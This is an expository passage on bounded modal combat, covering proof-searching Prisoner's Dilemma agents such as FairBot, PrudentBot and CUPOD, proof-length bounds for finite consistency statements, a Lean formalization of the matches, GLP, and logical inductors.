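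A shorter proof has to show that no short contradiction exists. PA refutes "DefectBot cooperates with FairBotₖ" in a few lines, so a proof of this sentence in k characters would give a contradiction in slightly more than k. Conversely, a contradiction a little shorter than k would give a proof of the sentence within k characters, because anything follows from a contradiction. Proving that FairBotₖ defects against DefectBot is therefore about as hard as proving ¬□ₖ⊥, which logicians call a *finite consistency statement*.

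### How long a proof of finite consistency must be

Duclaux and colleagues use a program called AntiBot to show that proving a search will fail can require a long proof. AntiBotₖ looks for a proof of at most k characters that it defects against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Let p be the sentence "AntiBotₖ defects against its own copy", so that PA proves p ↔ ¬□ₖp. If AntiBotₖ found a proof of p, it would cooperate, and PA would have proved something false. So it finds none and defects. Therefore p is true, but every proof of it has more than k characters.

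This p is a finite version of Gödel's sentence, and it gives a lower bound on the length of consistency proofs. As before, let E(k) bound the length of a PA proof that a given proof of k characters exists.

1. If p had a proof of at most k characters, PA would prove □ₖp in at most E(k) characters.
2. Since p implies ¬□ₖp, PA would then have a contradiction of at most n characters, where n is k + E(k) + O(lg k).
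3. PA can carry out this reasoning for all k at once, so it proves ¬□ₙ⊥ → p in O(lg k) characters.
4. A proof of ¬□ₙ⊥ with L characters would therefore give a proof of p with L + O(lg k) characters. Since every proof of p has more than k, L is at least k − O(lg k).

If E(k) is about k¹⁶, the bound Duclaux and colleagues proved for their system, then n is also about k¹⁶, and L is at least about n^(1/16). Friedman's 1979 lower bound has this form, n^ε for some ε greater than 0. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) reports a stronger lower bound, a multiple of n/(log n)², for proof systems with an extra rule that lets a proof name an object satisfying a formula without repeating the formula each time.

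*Convincing Edward Nelson that PA is consistent* (Urquhart, 2018) cites the improved bound in discussing whether PA can prove that it has no proof of 0 = 1 shorter than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ symbols. For n = 2¹⁰⁰⁰, (log n)² is a million, or about 2²⁰, so the bound is about 2⁹⁸⁰ symbols, up to a constant factor, and nobody could write down a proof that long.

Friedman also asked whether proofs of polynomial length exist, and Pudlák showed in 1986 that they do, for PA and many other theories. PA cannot define truth for all sentences of arithmetic, but for each n it can define truth for formulas of at most n symbols. It can then show that every line of a proof that short is true, so no line is ⊥. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) states both bounds and derives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem from the lower one. If a theory proved its own consistency,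 substituting any number n into that proof would give a proof of only O(log n) symbols, which for large n is shorter than the lower bound of n^ε.

The same substitution works in PA+1, which has the consistency of PA as an axiom.

| Statement | Theory | Length of the shortest proof |
|---|---|---|
| PA has no contradiction within n characters | PA | at least n^ε, at most a polynomial in n |
| PA has no contradiction within n characters | PA+1 | O(lg n) |
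| PA+1 has no contradiction within n characters | PA | longer than any polynomial, Pudlák conjectures |

A proof of the conjecture in the last row would also prove that P ≠ NP, so Pudlák expects it to be extremely difficult.

These results describe how proof lengths grow but give few usable numbers. *Goedel's Second*, a mailing-list post about the 1979 manuscript, says that the manuscript was meant to give concrete figures for systems close to ordinary mathematical practice, and that progress on such figures is "rather unclear".

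### PrudentBot with a length limit

PrudentBot cooperates only with opponents that provably defect against DefectBot, and in the unbounded case it looks for this proof in PA+1. Suppose a bounded version uses PA for both of its searches, with a limit of m characters, and meets FairBotₖ. It needs a proof of roughly ¬□ₖ⊥ that fits within m characters. If m is a large enough polynomial in k, Pudlák's upper bound guarantees that the proof fits. If m is well below k^ε, the lower bound guarantees that it doesn't. When m = k, neither bound settles whether the proof fits. In that case, both players cooperate if PrudentBot finds the proof, and both defect otherwise.

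Critch and colleagues listed the existence of a bounded PrudentBot as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues answer it by defining one that searches a single theory, S, with the same limit k for both conditions, but its most important matches are undecided. Of the 14 opponents they tested it against, six, including FairBotₖ and PrudentBot's own copy, have outcomes that depend on whether a proof that a search failed fits within k characters.

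They add that a bounded agent has no stronger theory to turn to, only a larger limit. This is true in their framework because all their programs search the same theory. If the second search uses PA+1, as in the original PrudentBot, the difficulty disappears:

1. PA+1 proves in a single proof that FairBotₖ defects against DefectBot for every k. Applying this to a particular k adds only O(lg k) characters, so for large k the second search succeeds.
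2. PA can verify that it succeeds. So PA can also show that a proof of mutual cooperation with at most k/2 characters would lead both players to cooperate.
3. By the bounded Löb theorem, they do cooperate for all large k.

The argument also covers two copies of this PrudentBot, because the failure of each copy's first search, which uses PA, implies that the copy defects against DefectBot. This PrudentBot still defects against CooperateBot, since PA+1 is sound.

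Keeping PA for the second search and raising only that search's limit to a polynomial in k also works. This requires PA to verify that the consistency proofs exist for every k, not just to have them. *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) states that a theory much weaker than PA can verify this.

The larger limit does not help in the same way against a FairBot that searches PA+1. PrudentBot would then need PA proofs of the finite consistency of PA+1, and the length of these proofs probably grows faster than any polynomial. Even if short proofs existed, PA could not prove that they exist for every k, because PA+1 could then conclude that all these finite consistency statements are true and so prove its own consistency. The Löbian argument for cooperation would therefore fail at its second step.

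### The agents and open problems of 2022

Besides FairBotₖ, Critch and colleagues studied several other bounded programs, including CUPOD(k), which cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. CUPOD(k) never exploits anyone, because it defects only against opponents that defect. The bounded Löb theorem implies that, for large k, two copies of CUPOD(k) defect against each other, just as they would with no limit on proof length. Many readers had expected CUPOD(k) to achieve mutual cooperation more easily than FairBotₖ, which is more defensive.

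CIMCIC(k) cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Two copies cooperate with each other. A proof of mutual cooperation with at most k/2 characters extends in a few lines to a proof of that implication, so the theorem applies again. CIMCIC(k) also cooperates with FairBotₖ, and it is unexploitable.

The paper treats these programs as models of institutions that can inspect each other's rules. It suggests that an organization about to reveal its inner workings should first replace policies like CUPOD's with policies like FairBot's. This is an analogy, because the theorems assume agents that can precisely represent their own reasoning and its cost, and few institutions can.

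The paper poses ten open problems. Duclaux and colleagues address four of them.

| Problem | State after the 2026 formalization |
|---|---|
| 1. Prove Löb's theorem with a proof that refers to itself | unchanged |
| 2. Find when populations containing FairBotₖ evolve to reward verifiable cooperation | unchanged |
| 3. FairBotₖ against CUPOD(k) | settled: FairBotₖ defects, CUPOD(k) cooperates |
| 4. Run two FairBots on an ordinary computer | unchanged |
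| 5. CUPOD(k) against CIMCIC(k) | reduced to two questions about proof length |
| 6. FairBotₖ against DIMCID(k) | settled for large k: both defect |
| 7. Extend GL to track proof lengths | unchanged |
| 8. Calculate the limit each agent needs | unchanged |
| 9. Build a bounded PrudentBot | built, with its main matches undecided |
| 10. Build a bounded agent for a game with three moves | unchanged |

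Problem 6 follows from the result that DIMCID(k) defects against every program when k is large. FairBotₖ then has no proof that DIMCID(k) cooperates, so it also defects.

Problem 10 adds a move called encroachment, which is more tempting and more harmful than defection. The agent should cooperate if it can prove mutual cooperation, defect if it can prove only mutual defection, and otherwise encroach. To predict that the agent will defect, an opponent has to show that the agent's search for a proof of mutual cooperation fails, so the difficulty of certifying failure arises here too.

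### Symmetry between cooperation and defection

In problem 3, FairBotₖ would cooperate only if it proved that CUPOD(k)'s search fails, and CUPOD(k) would defect only if it proved that FairBotₖ's search fails. Critch and colleagues considered a symmetry argument, since each program's rule is the other's with C and D swapped. They rejected it because swapping the letters in the programs does not swap them inside the proof checker.

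Duclaux and colleagues designed their proof system to remove this objection. S consists of PA with two extra constants, one for each move, and an axiom stating that one of them is 0 and the other is 1. The axiom does not fix which is which. Exchanging the constants throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof, and it has the same length because every symbol counts as one. The argument then takes three steps:

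1. If a program finds a proof within its limit, the program with C and D exchanged finds the exchanged proof within the same limit.
2. FairBotₖ and CUPOD(k) are each other's exchanged versions, so they make opposite moves when they meet.
3. FairBotₖ never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CUPOD(k) cooperates.

This holds for every k and requires no estimate of how long a proof of failure would be. It does depend on S, because in a system that treats the two moves differently, a proof about one program might fit within the limit when the exchanged proof does not.

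### The Lean formalization

The Lean 4 code represents a program as an expression built from a few basic operations, such as returning a fixed move, running another program, branching on the result and searching for a proof. A separate data type represents formulas, which can express that one program makes a certain move against another, that two programs are identical, or that a formula has a proof of at most k symbols. For each pair of programs, a theorem in a standard form gives both moves and specifies whether the programs make them for every k or only for all sufficiently large k.

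The code proves whether a search for proofs would succeed instead of running the search, which would take too long. If the sentence is false, soundness guarantees that the search fails at every k. If the sentence is true in all models of S for every k, a single proof covers every k and fits once k is large enough. If proving the sentence would make it true, the bounded Löb theorem applies.

The project took about two months and contains around 11,000 theorems and lemmas. Lean checks all of them, so to trust the results, a reader needs to inspect only ten definitions and the logic library by Saitou and Noguchi that the project builds on. The researchers designed these definitions and the main statements themselves.

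The main table covers 12 programs, which form 78 pairs if each program's match against its copy is included. The formalization decides 69 pairs and leaves 9 open. Every open pair includes FairBotₖ or CIMCIC(k), and the other player is one of six programs:

- **DBot** runs its opponent against DefectBot and makes the opposite move.
- **EBot** defects if its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise it cooperates with any opponent that cooperates with CooperateBot, and gives the rest one further test.
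- **CupodTrollBot** defects if it proves that its opponent is exactly CUPOD(k), and otherwise cooperates.
- **DupocTrollBot** does the same for FairBotₖ.
- **DIMDID(k)** defects if it proves that its own defection implies its opponent's, and otherwise cooperates.
- **CUPOD(k)** is the program from problem 3.

| Opponent | FairBotₖ against it | CIMCIC(k) against it |
|---|---|---|
| DBot | open | open |
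| EBot | open | open |
| CupodTrollBot | open | open |
| DIMDID(k) | open | CIMCIC(k) defects, DIMDID(k) cooperates |
| CUPOD(k) | FairBotₖ defects, CUPOD(k) cooperates | open |
| DupocTrollBot | both defect | open |

When FairBotₖ plays CupodTrollBot, CupodTrollBot's search fails at every k because FairBotₖ is not CUPOD(k), so CupodTrollBot cooperates. FairBotₖ cooperates in return only if it proves within k symbols that CupodTrollBot will cooperate. Since CupodTrollBot cooperates only because its own k-symbol search fails, FairBotₖ's cooperation depends on whether a proof of that failure fits within k symbols.

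Duclaux and colleagues trace all nine cases to the length of finite consistency proofs. In each case they show that if the agent finds the proof it needs within k symbols, then S can prove in k + O((log k)²) symbols that it has no contradiction of up to k − O(log k) symbols. Nobody knows whether S has consistency proofs this short. If it doesn't, the agents' searches fail, so proving this would settle the open matches. Proving that S does have such proofs might leave some matches open, because the agent's proof has to fit within k symbols and the estimate allows slightly more.

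The answer could also depend on the proof system. Pudlák (1998) explains in *The Lengths of Proofs* that the usual systems can simulate one another with at most a polynomial increase in length. For most purposes that increase doesn't matter, but here even doubling a proof's length could put it over the limit.

In problem 5, the outcome of the match between CUPOD(k) and CIMCIC(k) depends on two such searches. If CIMCIC(k) finds its proof, both players cooperate. If it does not, but CUPOD(k) proves that CIMCIC(k) defects, both defect. If both searches fail, CUPOD(k) cooperates and CIMCIC(k) defects.

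Duclaux and colleagues first assumed that the undecided searches fail, then repeated the analysis assuming that they succeed. They simulated populations of eight programs in which the more successful ones spread. When the searches were assumed to fail, all 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation. When they were assumed to succeed, 959 did, and the other 41 were still defecting when the simulation stopped. Whether the searches succeed therefore has little effect on the overall result for this collection of programs.

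### Simulating the opponent instead

A program can avoid proofs by simulating its opponent. Cooper and colleagues' program, known as ε-grounded FairBot, cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise copies its opponent's simulated move. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that this simulator cooperates with FairBot and CIMCIC. The argument for FairBot uses Löb's theorem, since a proof that the simulator cooperates would make FairBot cooperate, and the simulator would copy that move. The argument for CIMCIC doesn't need the theorem, because CIMCIC can prove directly that the simulator would copy its cooperation.

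Because ε-grounded FairBot simulates its opponent, its defection is easy to predict. It defects against DefectBot with probability 1 − ε, and PA proves this from the program's code without assuming that PA is consistent. A bounded PrudentBot that uses only PA can therefore verify this behavior, though it may be unable to verify that FairBotₖ defects against DefectBot. But PrudentBot must also tolerate the simulator's occasional cooperation with DefectBot. Oesterheld's PrudentBot requires its opponent to defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ, so it cooperates with the simulator only if θ is at most 1 − ε.

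Defectors can exploit the simulator, however. With payoffs of 3 for defecting against a cooperator and 1 for mutual defection, DefectBot gets 1 + 2ε on average against it. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, so defection is unprofitable only if ε is at most 1/2. A smaller ε gives defectors less but makes the chain of simulations longer.

Oesterheld argued that simulation needs less computation than proof search. Critch and colleagues reply that proof search can be faster if the programs try the most promising proofs first, since one good proof replaces the whole chain of simulations. Their reply applies only when a proof exists. Against DefectBot, FairBotₖ has to check every text of up to k characters before it defects, whatever order it tries them in, and a simulator that runs FairBotₖ in that match has to wait for it to finish.

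When an agent simulates its opponent, the opponent may have to prove that a proof search fails. EBot runs FairBotₖ against DefectBot and CooperateBot, finds that it defects against the first and cooperates with the second, and so cooperates with it. To cooperate in return, FairBotₖ must prove that EBot cooperates, which requires proving that its own search against DefectBot fails. If that proof does not fit within k characters, FairBotₖ defects and exploits EBot.

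## Agents that provability logic cannot describe

With no limit on proof length, the height-by-height calculation gives any modal agent's move against any other modal agent. But an agent can search for proofs without being a modal agent. Its rule may refer to every possible opponent, or it may use theories that GL's single box cannot describe. It may also rely on a theory that proves falsehoods. Other agents may act on probabilities instead of proofs.

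### Asking about every opponent

Barasz and colleagues left open how to study agents whose rules contain quantifiers. Their example, simplified, is an agent X that cooperates with Y exactly when PA proves that Y is unexploitable and that Y cooperates with X.

Y is unexploitable if every agent Z that Y cooperates with also cooperates with Y. A formula of GL has finitely many variables, each standing for one sentence, so it can cover Y's matches against a few named agents but not against every Z. By Tarski's theorem, PA cannot express the condition for all agents either, because an agent's move can be any sentence of arithmetic. Z therefore ranges here only over agents whose formulas have at most some fixed complexity, high enough to include X and the usual modal agents.

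Even so, no modal formula describes X. Let L be an agent that cooperates with X and nobody else. Let L′ do the same, except that it also cooperates with any opponent whose code number is at least as large as the code of some PA proof of ⊥. No such proof exists, so L and L′ always make the same moves. For each particular opponent, PA can confirm this by checking finitely many numbers. L and L′ are therefore behaviorally equivalent, and a modal agent would have to treat them alike. X does not:

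- L cooperates only with X, so L is unexploitable exactly when X cooperates with it. X therefore cooperates with L exactly when PA proves that X does, and by Löb's theorem PA proves it.
- If PA had a proof of ⊥, L′ would cooperate with every DefectBot whose code was long enough. A proof that L′ is unexploitable would therefore show that PA is consistent. PA has no such proof, so X defects against L′.

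PA proves of each opponent separately that L and L′ treat it alike, but it does not prove the general statement that they treat all opponents alike. The general statement would follow from the Barcan formula, ∀x □A(x) → □∀x A(x), but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simple counterexample to that formula. PA proves of each number that it does not code a proof of ⊥, but it does not prove that no number does.

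X also defects against FairBot, and giving X the theory PA+n does not help. Let Zₙ be the agent that cooperates exactly when □ⁿ⊥ is true. FairBot cooperates with Zₙ exactly when □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ is true, so at height n FairBot cooperates and Zₙ defects. PA+n therefore cannot prove that Zₙ fails to exploit FairBot. PA+(n+1) can prove this, but it cannot prove the same of Zₙ₊₁.

Assuming the consistency of some much stronger theory does not let PA prove FairBot unexploitable either. This follows from a theorem that Saitou and Noguchi state but have not yet checked in Lean. It covers all extra axioms of the form "every number passes a certain check", as long as they are consistent with PA and a computer can list them. Every consistency statement has this form. A version of X that searches for proofs in ZF does cooperate with FairBot, because ZF proves that PA is sound, but it defects against a FairBot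 that also searches ZF.

### Vardanyan's theorem

The arguments about L, L′ and FairBot each covered one case. For modal agents, GL replaces such arguments with a general method, and logicians hoped to extend GL to formulas with quantifiers. *An Escape from Vardanyan's Theorem* (de Almeida Borges and Joosten, 2021) recounts how this hope failed. Adding the rules for quantifiers to GL seemed enough until Franco Montagna found a valid principle that the resulting system did not prove. Vardanyan and Vann McGee then independently showed that no system of axioms could be complete.

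A quantified modal formula is valid if PA proves every translation of it into arithmetic. In other words, for every translation there is a proof, and a computer can check whether a given proof is correct. Logicians call a property Π⁰₂ if it has this form, "for every x there is a y" followed by a check that a computer can carry out. Vardanyan's theorem states that validity is Π⁰₂-complete, meaning that it is at least as hard to decide as any other Π⁰₂ property, such as whether a program halts on every input. Therefore, no algorithm can list all and only the valid formulas.

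Vardanyan proved that this remains true for formulas with a single one-place predicate and no boxes inside boxes. Albert Visser and Maartje de Jonge extended the theorem to a wide range of theories besides PA. The set of formulas whose translations are all *true* is even more complex, since Sergei Artemov showed that no formula of arithmetic defines it.

The theorem does not apply to some restricted languages. The logic of formulas with only one individual variable is decidable. One such formula, ∀z (□Q(z) → Q(z)), expresses that FairBot is unexploitable, where Q(z) means that z cooperates with FairBot. A rule like X's needs a second variable, because it must cover every Y as well as every Z. De Almeida Borges and Joosten's logic, QRC₁, is decidable and allows any number of variables, but its formulas contain neither negation nor "if", so they cannot define exploitability.

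Quantified GL also lacks the fixed-point property, so even when an agent's rule is easy to write down, its matches are not guaranteed to reduce to sentences without self-reference.

### Agents that search different theories

Two FairBots can cooperate even if their theories contradict each other, as PA with the axiom □⊥ and PA+1 do. Barasz and colleagues give a condition that guarantees cooperation. There must be a theory S such that:

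1. Löb's theorem holds for S.
2. Both FairBots' theories prove everything that S proves.
3. S proves that they do.

By the third requirement, S proves that if S proves mutual cooperation, then both FairBots cooperate. By Löb's theorem, S therefore proves that both cooperate. In the match between the FairBots that use the two contradictory theories, S is PA.

GL can describe that match with one box, because each theory adds a letterless sentence to PA. Other theories need their own boxes, and Giorgi Japaridze's logic GLP provides infinitely many, written [0], [1], [2] and so on. In the reading that Mojtahedi and Sierra Miranda describe, [n]φ means that φ follows from PA together with all true Πₙ sentences. A Πₙ sentence begins with n alternating groups of quantifiers, starting with "for every", and ends with a condition that a computer can check. So [0] is the ordinary box, and the theory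 for [1] adds every true sentence of the form "every number passes a certain check". No computer can list those axioms, so an agent that uses [1] needs a stronger oracle than FairBot's.

Beklemishev and Wang (2024), in *Periodic frames*, give GLP the axioms and rules of GL for each box and two further principles:

- [m]φ → [n]φ, if m ≤ n
- ⟨m⟩φ → [n]⟨m⟩φ, if m < n

Here ⟨m⟩φ abbreviates ¬[m]¬φ, so the second principle means that if φ is consistent with one theory, every later theory proves that it is.

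GLP proves [1]([0]φ → φ) for every φ. If [0]φ is true, so is [1]φ. If [0]φ is false, ¬φ is consistent with PA, so the theory for [1] proves ¬[0]φ. Either way, that theory proves [0]φ → φ. Repeating this step shows that GLP proves [1]¬□ⁿ⊥ for every n. A PrudentBot that used [1] for its second search would therefore cooperate with a FairBot that searches PA+n, for any n, and would still defect against CooperateBot.

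The diagrams of worlds and arrows that make GL easy to calculate with do not work for GLP. In any frame where GLP's axioms are valid, only [0] can have arrows. To see why [1] can have none, suppose world w has a [1]-arrow to world x.

1. Since [0]φ → [1]φ is valid, w also has a [0]-arrow to x.
2. Let φ be true only at x. Then ⟨0⟩φ is true at w, and by the other principle [1]⟨0⟩φ is true there too.
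3. So ⟨0⟩φ is true at x, which means that x has a [0]-arrow to a world where φ is true. The only such world is x.
4. Löb's axiom for [0] does not allow a world to see itself.

Hence [1] has no arrows, and the frame makes [1]⊥ true everywhere, although GLP does not prove it. A single model with fixed truth values for the variables can avoid this problem because it need not make the axioms true under every valuation. Beklemishev and Wang describe a class of such models as constructive but rather complicated. Their alternative uses the infinite ordinals up to ε₀, with a different notion of nearness for each box, and lets formulas stand only for sets of ordinals that follow a repeating pattern. *On the unification problem for GLP* (2024) describes a simpler option, the logic J, which weakens the principle [m]φ → [n]φ and has finite frames. But the argument that PrudentBot can trust [1] used the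 full principle.

### When the theory proves falsehoods

FairBot's guarantee against exploitation depends on its theory, T, never proving that a defector cooperates. How sound T must be depends on the opponent. If the opponent always halts, PA can prove what it outputs by following the computation. If T includes PA and is consistent, it cannot also prove that the opponent outputs something else. FairBot is then safe against every program that halts, even if T has a false axiom.

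Modal agents are harder to predict, because their moves depend on searches that may never end. A reader of the forum post *yet more modal combat*, about an agent that searches two theories, suggested that soundness for a limited class of sentences would be enough. If T is Σ₁-sound, meaning that it never falsely proves that a search succeeds, then it proves nothing false about a modal agent's move. Such a move is described by claims that a search succeeds, combined using "and", "or" and "not". If T proved a false combination, it would also prove a false sentence of the form "search 1 succeeds or search 2 fails". Because that sentence is false, search 2 succeeds, and T can prove that it does. T would then also prove that search 1 succeeds, which is false and contradicts Σ₁-soundness.

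Without Σ₁-soundness, modal agents can exploit FairBot. Suppose all the agents search for proofs in T, □ stands for provability in T, and n is the smallest number for which T proves □ⁿ⊥. Because T proves □ⁿ⊥ but not □ⁿ⁻¹⊥, the sentence □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ is true and □ⁿ⊥ is false. These truth values occur together only at height n, so the agents' actual moves are the ones at height n, not those at large heights. This agrees with the classification that Saitou and Noguchi checked in Lean.

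If T is PA with the axiom □⊥, then n is 1. Let FairBot play PB′, the version of PrudentBot that uses the same theory for both searches.

| Height | 0 | 1 | 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D |
| PB′ against FairBot | C | D | D |
| FairBot against PB′ | C | C | D |

With a sound theory both players defect, but with this T they make the moves given by height 1, where PB′ exploits FairBot. What T proves depends only on height 0, so T proves that PB′ cooperates.

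The number n can depend on how the theory's axioms are defined in arithmetic. *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) reports Beklemishev's result that if a theory is not Σ₁-sound, different definitions of its axioms can give any n from 1 up. The outcome of a match can therefore depend on how a programmer writes down the axioms.

### Agents that choose at random

Matching pennies has no equilibrium between modal agents because they are deterministic. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* proves that if one player picks an agent at random, from any distribution, the other has an agent that wins with probability as close to 1 as desired. In an equilibrium, both players would therefore have to win with probability 1, which is impossible because only one can win.

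In the ordinary game, both players tossing a fair coin is an equilibrium. The modal version has no equilibrium because any randomness comes before the match, when a player chooses an agent. Once the match begins, the opponent's agent can reason about the agent that was chosen.

The post therefore also covers agents that choose among finitely many lotteries over their moves. Their rules refer to what PA proves about polynomial inequalities between the other players' probabilities. The probabilities must be algebraic numbers (solutions of polynomial equations with integer coefficients) so that PA can decide every such inequality, and the height-by-height calculation then still works. Every game between these agents has an equilibrium, since each player can submit an agent that ignores its opponents and plays that player's part in an equilibrium of the ordinary game.

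That equilibrium may be Pareto inefficient, meaning that another outcome would make one player better off without making the other worse off. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma where exploiting a cooperator has a payoff of 10, every equilibrium between agents up to a fixed level is inefficient in this way. It is not known whether every game has a Pareto-efficient equilibrium when the levels are unlimited.

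### Belief instead of proof

Löb's theorem fails if □φ means that an agent gives φ a probability of at least 0.9. If the agent can prove that contradictions have probability 0, it can prove ¬□⊥, which is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥. If Löb's theorem held for this box, the agent could then prove ⊥.

Löb's proof breaks down at internal necessitation, the step from □ψ to □□ψ, where ψ is a sentence equivalent to □ψ → φ. A consistent agent cannot know its own probabilities exactly, because some sentences refer to their own probabilities. If ψ has a probability of at least 0.901, the agent can be nearly certain that the probability is at least 0.9, but a probability of exactly 0.9 leaves no such margin. The argument therefore proves at best that φ follows if ψ's probability is at least 0.901, whereas proving ψ requires showing that φ follows if the probability is at least 0.9. The gap between these two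 thresholds can be made as small as desired, but it cannot be eliminated.

*Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* proposes a probabilistic form of Payor's lemma that might restore the proof of cooperation lost along with Löb's theorem. Some researchers moved instead to *logical inductors*, which *Logical Induction* (2016) introduced. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them as it computes further, so that no efficient betting strategy can win unlimited money from it while risking only a limited amount. A commenter on the post about matching pennies calls modal combat "increasingly deprecated" compared with the study of how logical inductors make decisions.

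Logical inductors have a form of the self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out for PA. Roughly, a logical inductor's current probability for φ, conditional on its later giving φ a probability above 0.95, is at least 0.95. This holds even if its current unconditional probability for φ is low. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) adds that logical inductors can have accurate beliefs about their own current beliefs without paradox.

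The inductor can trust its later probabilities only approximately. For example, a sentence can be equivalent to "the inductor will later give this sentence a probability below 0.5". If the later probability is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false, so the inductor should not defer to that probability. *Logical Induction* allows for this by replacing the sharp cutoff at 0.5 with a gradual one.

Matches are harder to predict when the agents use logical inductors instead of provability. A modal agent's move can be read from a short table, while a logical inductor's probabilities come from a long computation. The inductor's guarantees concern what happens as that computation runs forever.

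### What would have happened otherwise

GL can be used to predict which action an agent takes, but an agent that is still deciding needs to know what each action would lead to. GL's arrow does not express this, because a → u is true whenever a is false. If PA proves that an agent will not take action a, it therefore proves both that a implies the best outcome and that a implies the worst. The agent that wrongly takes the $5 in the five-and-ten problem relies on an implication of this kind.

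Barasz and colleagues nevertheless describe provability as "a genuine framework for counterfactual reasoning". This is partly justified, because □(a → u) is a stronger claim than a → u. It requires u to be true at every lower height where the agent takes action a, so it is not vacuous if there is such a height. An agent can guarantee such a height for each action by immediately taking any action that PA proves it will not take. With two actions, it takes one at height 0 and the other at height 1, and begins to deliberate at height 2. PA then cannot rule out either action, so it cannot prove an implication about either one merely by proving that the "if" part is false.

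These implications can still mislead, because they describe what happens at heights 0 and 1, where PA is inconsistent or proves its own inconsistency. This is harmless in fair problems, where the payoff depends only on the action. But the added rule does not help modal UDT in the earlier choice between a safe action and a risky one that gives the worst payoff if PA proves that the agent will not take it. The rule makes the agent take the risky action exactly when PA proves that the agent won't, so PA still proves that this action leads to the worst payoff, and the agent still chooses the safe one.

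Most matches between modal agents are like the risky action, because the opponent responds to what PA proves about a move rather than to the move itself. A programmer choosing which agent to submit can avoid this problem by comparing whole agents. Against FairBot, CooperateBot gets 2 and DefectBot gets 1, and GL gives both results without using a conditional whose antecedent is false.

This comparison is a sound way to choose which program to submit, but it does not determine what a given program would have scored by acting differently. For example, suppose the opponent cooperates unless PA proves that the other player defects. DefectBot scores 1 against it. An agent that cooperates exactly when □⊥ is true also defects, but PA cannot prove that it does, so the opponent cooperates and the agent scores 3. CooperateBot scores 2, and whether it would have done better by defecting depends on which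 of these two programs replaces it.
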